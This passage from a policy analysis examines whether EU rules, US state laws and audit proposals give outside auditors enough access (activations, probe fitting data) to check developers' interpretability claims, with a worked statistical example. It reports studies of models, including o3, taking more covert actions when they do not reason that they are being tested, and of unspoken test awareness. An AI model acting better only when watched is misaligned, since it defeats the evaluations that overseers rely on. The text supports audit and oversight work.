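Appendix 3.4 says evaluation teams should receive access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", enough time (at least 20 business days in most cases), and information including "relevant training data, test sets, and past model evaluation results". Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer can't find anyone qualified. An evaluator could argue that a probe's validation texts are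 test sets and that its fitting texts are relevant training data. The second argument is weaker, because "training data" more naturally means the text the model itself learned from.

After release, outside evaluators are entitled to less. Measure 3.5 gives them the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, but not activations. This makes system cards harder to check, since they usually come out with the model.

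Developers who follow the Code also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to establish an evaluation's quality. If all five were correctly labeled, the true share of wrong labels could still be as high as 52%, the upper end of the 95% interval (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so when a claim depends on a probe.

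The Commission can also investigate for itself. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and include requesting documents, getting access to models, and fining a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's weights, the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the developer can't watch the tests.

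This should be enough to read activations and steer the model. But the regulation covers access to the model, and a file of stories isn't part of it, so the Commission would probably have to get the fitting data through its power to request documents. It would also need people who can refit a probe. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

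### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), both laws generally require developers to assess their models' risks and disclose how they manage them, for example in system cards and incident reports. A developer can mention a probe in such a document without showing anyone the probe's data.

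Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies, but it can't make payment depend on the result.

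Whether a probe's fitting data is "reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor is checking. The audit covers compliance with the developer's own safety framework and with the law's disclosure rules, which ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer wrote that its model poses little risk of escaping control because a probe detected no deception, an auditor would have a good argument for seeing the probe's data. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor might find that a developer complied without learning whether its probe worked. Claims about a model's welfare would normally fall outside the audit, because the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

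| Provision | Activations | Fitting and validation data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU Code, outside evaluators before release | "As appropriate" | Arguable |
| EU Code, outside evaluators after release | Not listed | Not listed |
| Commission's own evaluations | Available if the Commission asks | Not named, but it can request documents |
| California and New York | No required audit | No required audit |
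| Illinois audits from 2028 | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary |

### What the main proposals would add

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the auditing nonprofit AVERI and many colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors get more access and take less on trust. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. The levels apply to whole audits, not individual claims, so the last column below is an inference about what they might mean for a probe.

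| Level | What the audit involves | Possible meaning for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice: a time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides | The auditor reads a description of the data |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | The auditor reads the texts and labels |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The auditor refits the probe and tests it on new texts |
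| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | The auditor can also prove that these texts produced the probe in use |

A probe is much simpler to audit than a company, so an auditor could refit one today even though a full AAL-3 audit isn't feasible. But a company could pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone checking the data behind its probes, because the auditors had larger risks to examine.

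*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with AVERI, focuses on models that recognize when they are being tested. It recommends giving outside evaluators activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safety measures. If a developer steers its model to make it less aware of being tested, the paper recommends giving evaluators a "steerable endpoint" so they can do the same. It also recommends that outside evaluators have access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

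None of these requests mentions the texts used to build a probe. Parity might cover them if an internal team used them, but a developer could say that it had given equal access to the model and that the stories are a separate matter. Casper and colleagues made an earlier case for white-box audits in 2024, and their category of outside-the-box access comes closer to covering these texts.

These proposals aren't independent of one another. AVERI helped write two of them, and Casper and members of Apollo Research contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The argument that developers shouldn't be the only ones to check their own claims is still a good one.

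### The objections about security and cost

Giving more people access to a model's internals creates more opportunities to steal or tamper with it. The Code therefore directs developers to weigh these risks and to limit how many people can reach unreleased weights. Apollo Research thinks isolated testing environments can protect the developer but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the technical details.

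This is a strong objection to handing over activations in bulk but a weak one to showing an auditor the texts and labels, so an auditor could start by asking for those. If word counts alone can separate the two groups of texts, the developer has a problem to fix before anyone needs access to the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that audits cost more at higher levels of assurance and that automation won't remove all of the expense. Checking every feature a developer mentions in a system card would waste money and experts' time. But refitting a difference-of-means vector takes little compute. For expensive tools such as natural language autoencoders, an auditor may have to settle for testing the finished version.

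### Has an outsider tested a claim on the closed model?

Apollo Research cites no case in which an outside body checked an internal-state claim on the closed model itself. Anthropic produced the activation readings that Apollo discusses, which come from Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An outside body could have run such a check confidentially, but then the public would have no result to rely on.

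The closest example is a project that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on o3, a closed reasoning model. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it reasons that it is being tested, and the experiment required more than ordinary access. But the researchers edited o3's written reasoning, not its activations, so they didn't test a claim about its internal states. The project also wasn't an independent audit, because OpenAI took part.

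The same piece uses Anthropic's readings to argue for access. It reports that Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%, and treats the difference as a sign of what activations can uncover. That may be right, but access to activations alone wouldn't give outsiders the error rates of the tool that produced the 6.5% figure.

An auditor who receives only activations can fit a new probe but can't check the developer's. To look for confounds in the developer's probe, the auditor would need the probe itself and the data used to fit and validate it. This data is especially important when the probe is meant to detect a state that has no reliable labels, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

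### Demands that match the use

None of these laws or proposals lists the evidence needed to support a claim about a model's internal state. The list below is inferred from what worked and what failed in earlier studies. It is not an established standard, and no auditor is known to have used it.

What auditors should ask for depends on how the developer uses the interpretability reading. An auditor can check this by removing the reading from the developer's argument and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. If it holds on evidence the developer found by following up the reading, the reading only suggested a hypothesis. If it holds with less confidence, the reading was supporting evidence. If nothing else justifies the conclusion, it rests entirely on the reading.

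| Use | Data | Error rates | Baselines | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | A description of the fitting data, with any prompts | How many flags people reviewed and how many they confirmed | None | None |
| Support other evidence | Random samples of the fitting and validation texts, with labels | False alarms on texts from a different source | Word counts, text length and shuffled labels | One refit with new texts or another seed |
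| Carry a safety or welfare conclusion | All fitting and validation data and the finished tool, open to an auditor | False alarms and missed cases, with intervals, on the auditor's own texts | Those above, plus a randomized network and random steering vectors | A refit by the auditor, a second method fitted on different data, and new tests for each model version |

A hypothesis needs little support because other evidence will show whether it is true, as the faulty training examples did for Claude's Russian replies. A wrong reading there would only have wasted some of the researchers' time. But a finding that no worrying feature was active usually ends an investigation, so if a developer relies on it to dismiss a concern, it should meet the standard in the bottom row.

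The main danger with supporting evidence is counting the same evidence twice, for example when two tools fitted on the same stories agree. Developers should report every case in which a tool's reading agreed or disagreed with the other evidence, not just a few striking examples.

When a conclusion depends on a tool, tests of that tool also have to be recent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings come with stated assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For a probe, further training of the subject model should trigger a new test, because training can change what a direction in the model's activations represents.

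Developers have an incentive to describe a reading as only supporting evidence, so the auditor should decide which row applies. If the developer won't provide what that row requires, the auditor can still use the reading for a purpose that requires less. For example, the auditor can use a detector with unknown error rates to choose which transcripts to read, but should not use it to decide whether the model is safe.

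Nobody has a set of cases in which a model is known to suffer, so for welfare claims, error rates can measure only how accurately a tool detects the concept of distress in a text. A developer could use them to support the claim that a model represents its situation less negatively than an earlier one did, but not that it feels better. Auditors should also ask whether the tool's readings predict anything that the model's written answers don't.

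### An example: "the model rarely suspects a test"

Suppose a developer audits a new model in 1,000 conversations, and the developer's tool flags 20 of them (2%) as cases where the model suspected a test but didn't say so. The developer concludes that the model rarely suspects a test, so its good behavior should continue in ordinary use. A regulator would accept this conclusion if the true rate were below 5%. All these numbers are invented.

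If the developer uses the 20 flags only to choose which conversations to read and which scenarios to make more realistic, the regulator needs just a description of the tool. If the developer also has months of pilot use in which the model behaved as well as it did in the audits, the tool's reading supports that evidence, and the regulator should ask for a sample of the texts behind the tool. A word-count classifier would show whether the "test" and "real" texts differ in obvious ways. The developer should also run the tool on real conversations about equally dramatic subjects to see how often it raises a false alarm.

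Without the pilot, the reading carries the conclusion, and missed cases become the main concern. False alarms make the model look more suspicious than it is, so they can't make "rarely" wrongly seem true. If the tool catches a share s of the conversations in which the model is suspicious, then apart from sampling error

true rate ≤ flagged rate / s

If the tool flags 20 of 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the flagged rate goes up to 3.1%. The auditor can estimate s by running the tool on cases where the model is known to be suspicious. The table combines the top of the interval for the flagged rate with the bottom of the interval for s.

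| Known cases that the tool catches | Lowest plausible s | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% | About 7% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% | Just under 5% |
| 20 of 50 | 26% | About 12% |

The tool catches 80% of the known cases in both of the first two rows, but only the larger test would satisfy the regulator. Fifty cases isn't many, but even one reliable example of silent suspicion is hard to find. The auditor could instead use conversations in which the model openly says it suspects a test, or tell the model it is being tested. A tool might catch these substitutes easily and still miss the silent cases, so the estimate of s would probably be too high.

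With a steerable endpoint, the auditor could partly get around this by suppressing the model's representations of being tested, repeating the audits, and checking whether the model behaves worse. If it doesn't, the regulator has less reason to care how often the model suspects a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehavior from 2% to 4%, the auditor would need about 1,140 conversations with steering and the same number without.

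But a vector that misses the concept would also leave behavior unchanged, which would look reassuring. The auditor should therefore check that steering makes the model mention tests less often in conversations where it normally would, and that random vectors of the same size don't have this effect. A vector that passes both checks might still stop the model from mentioning tests without removing its suspicion that it is being tested. To judge that, the auditor would again want to see the texts used to compute the vector.

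With current methods, the reading could support the developer's conclusion but shouldn't be the main basis for it. The developer could accurately report that its tool flagged 2% of conversations, and the regulator could treat the misbehavior rate in the audits as possibly too low. Measure 4.1 of the Code already covers this uncertainty. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their own assessments.
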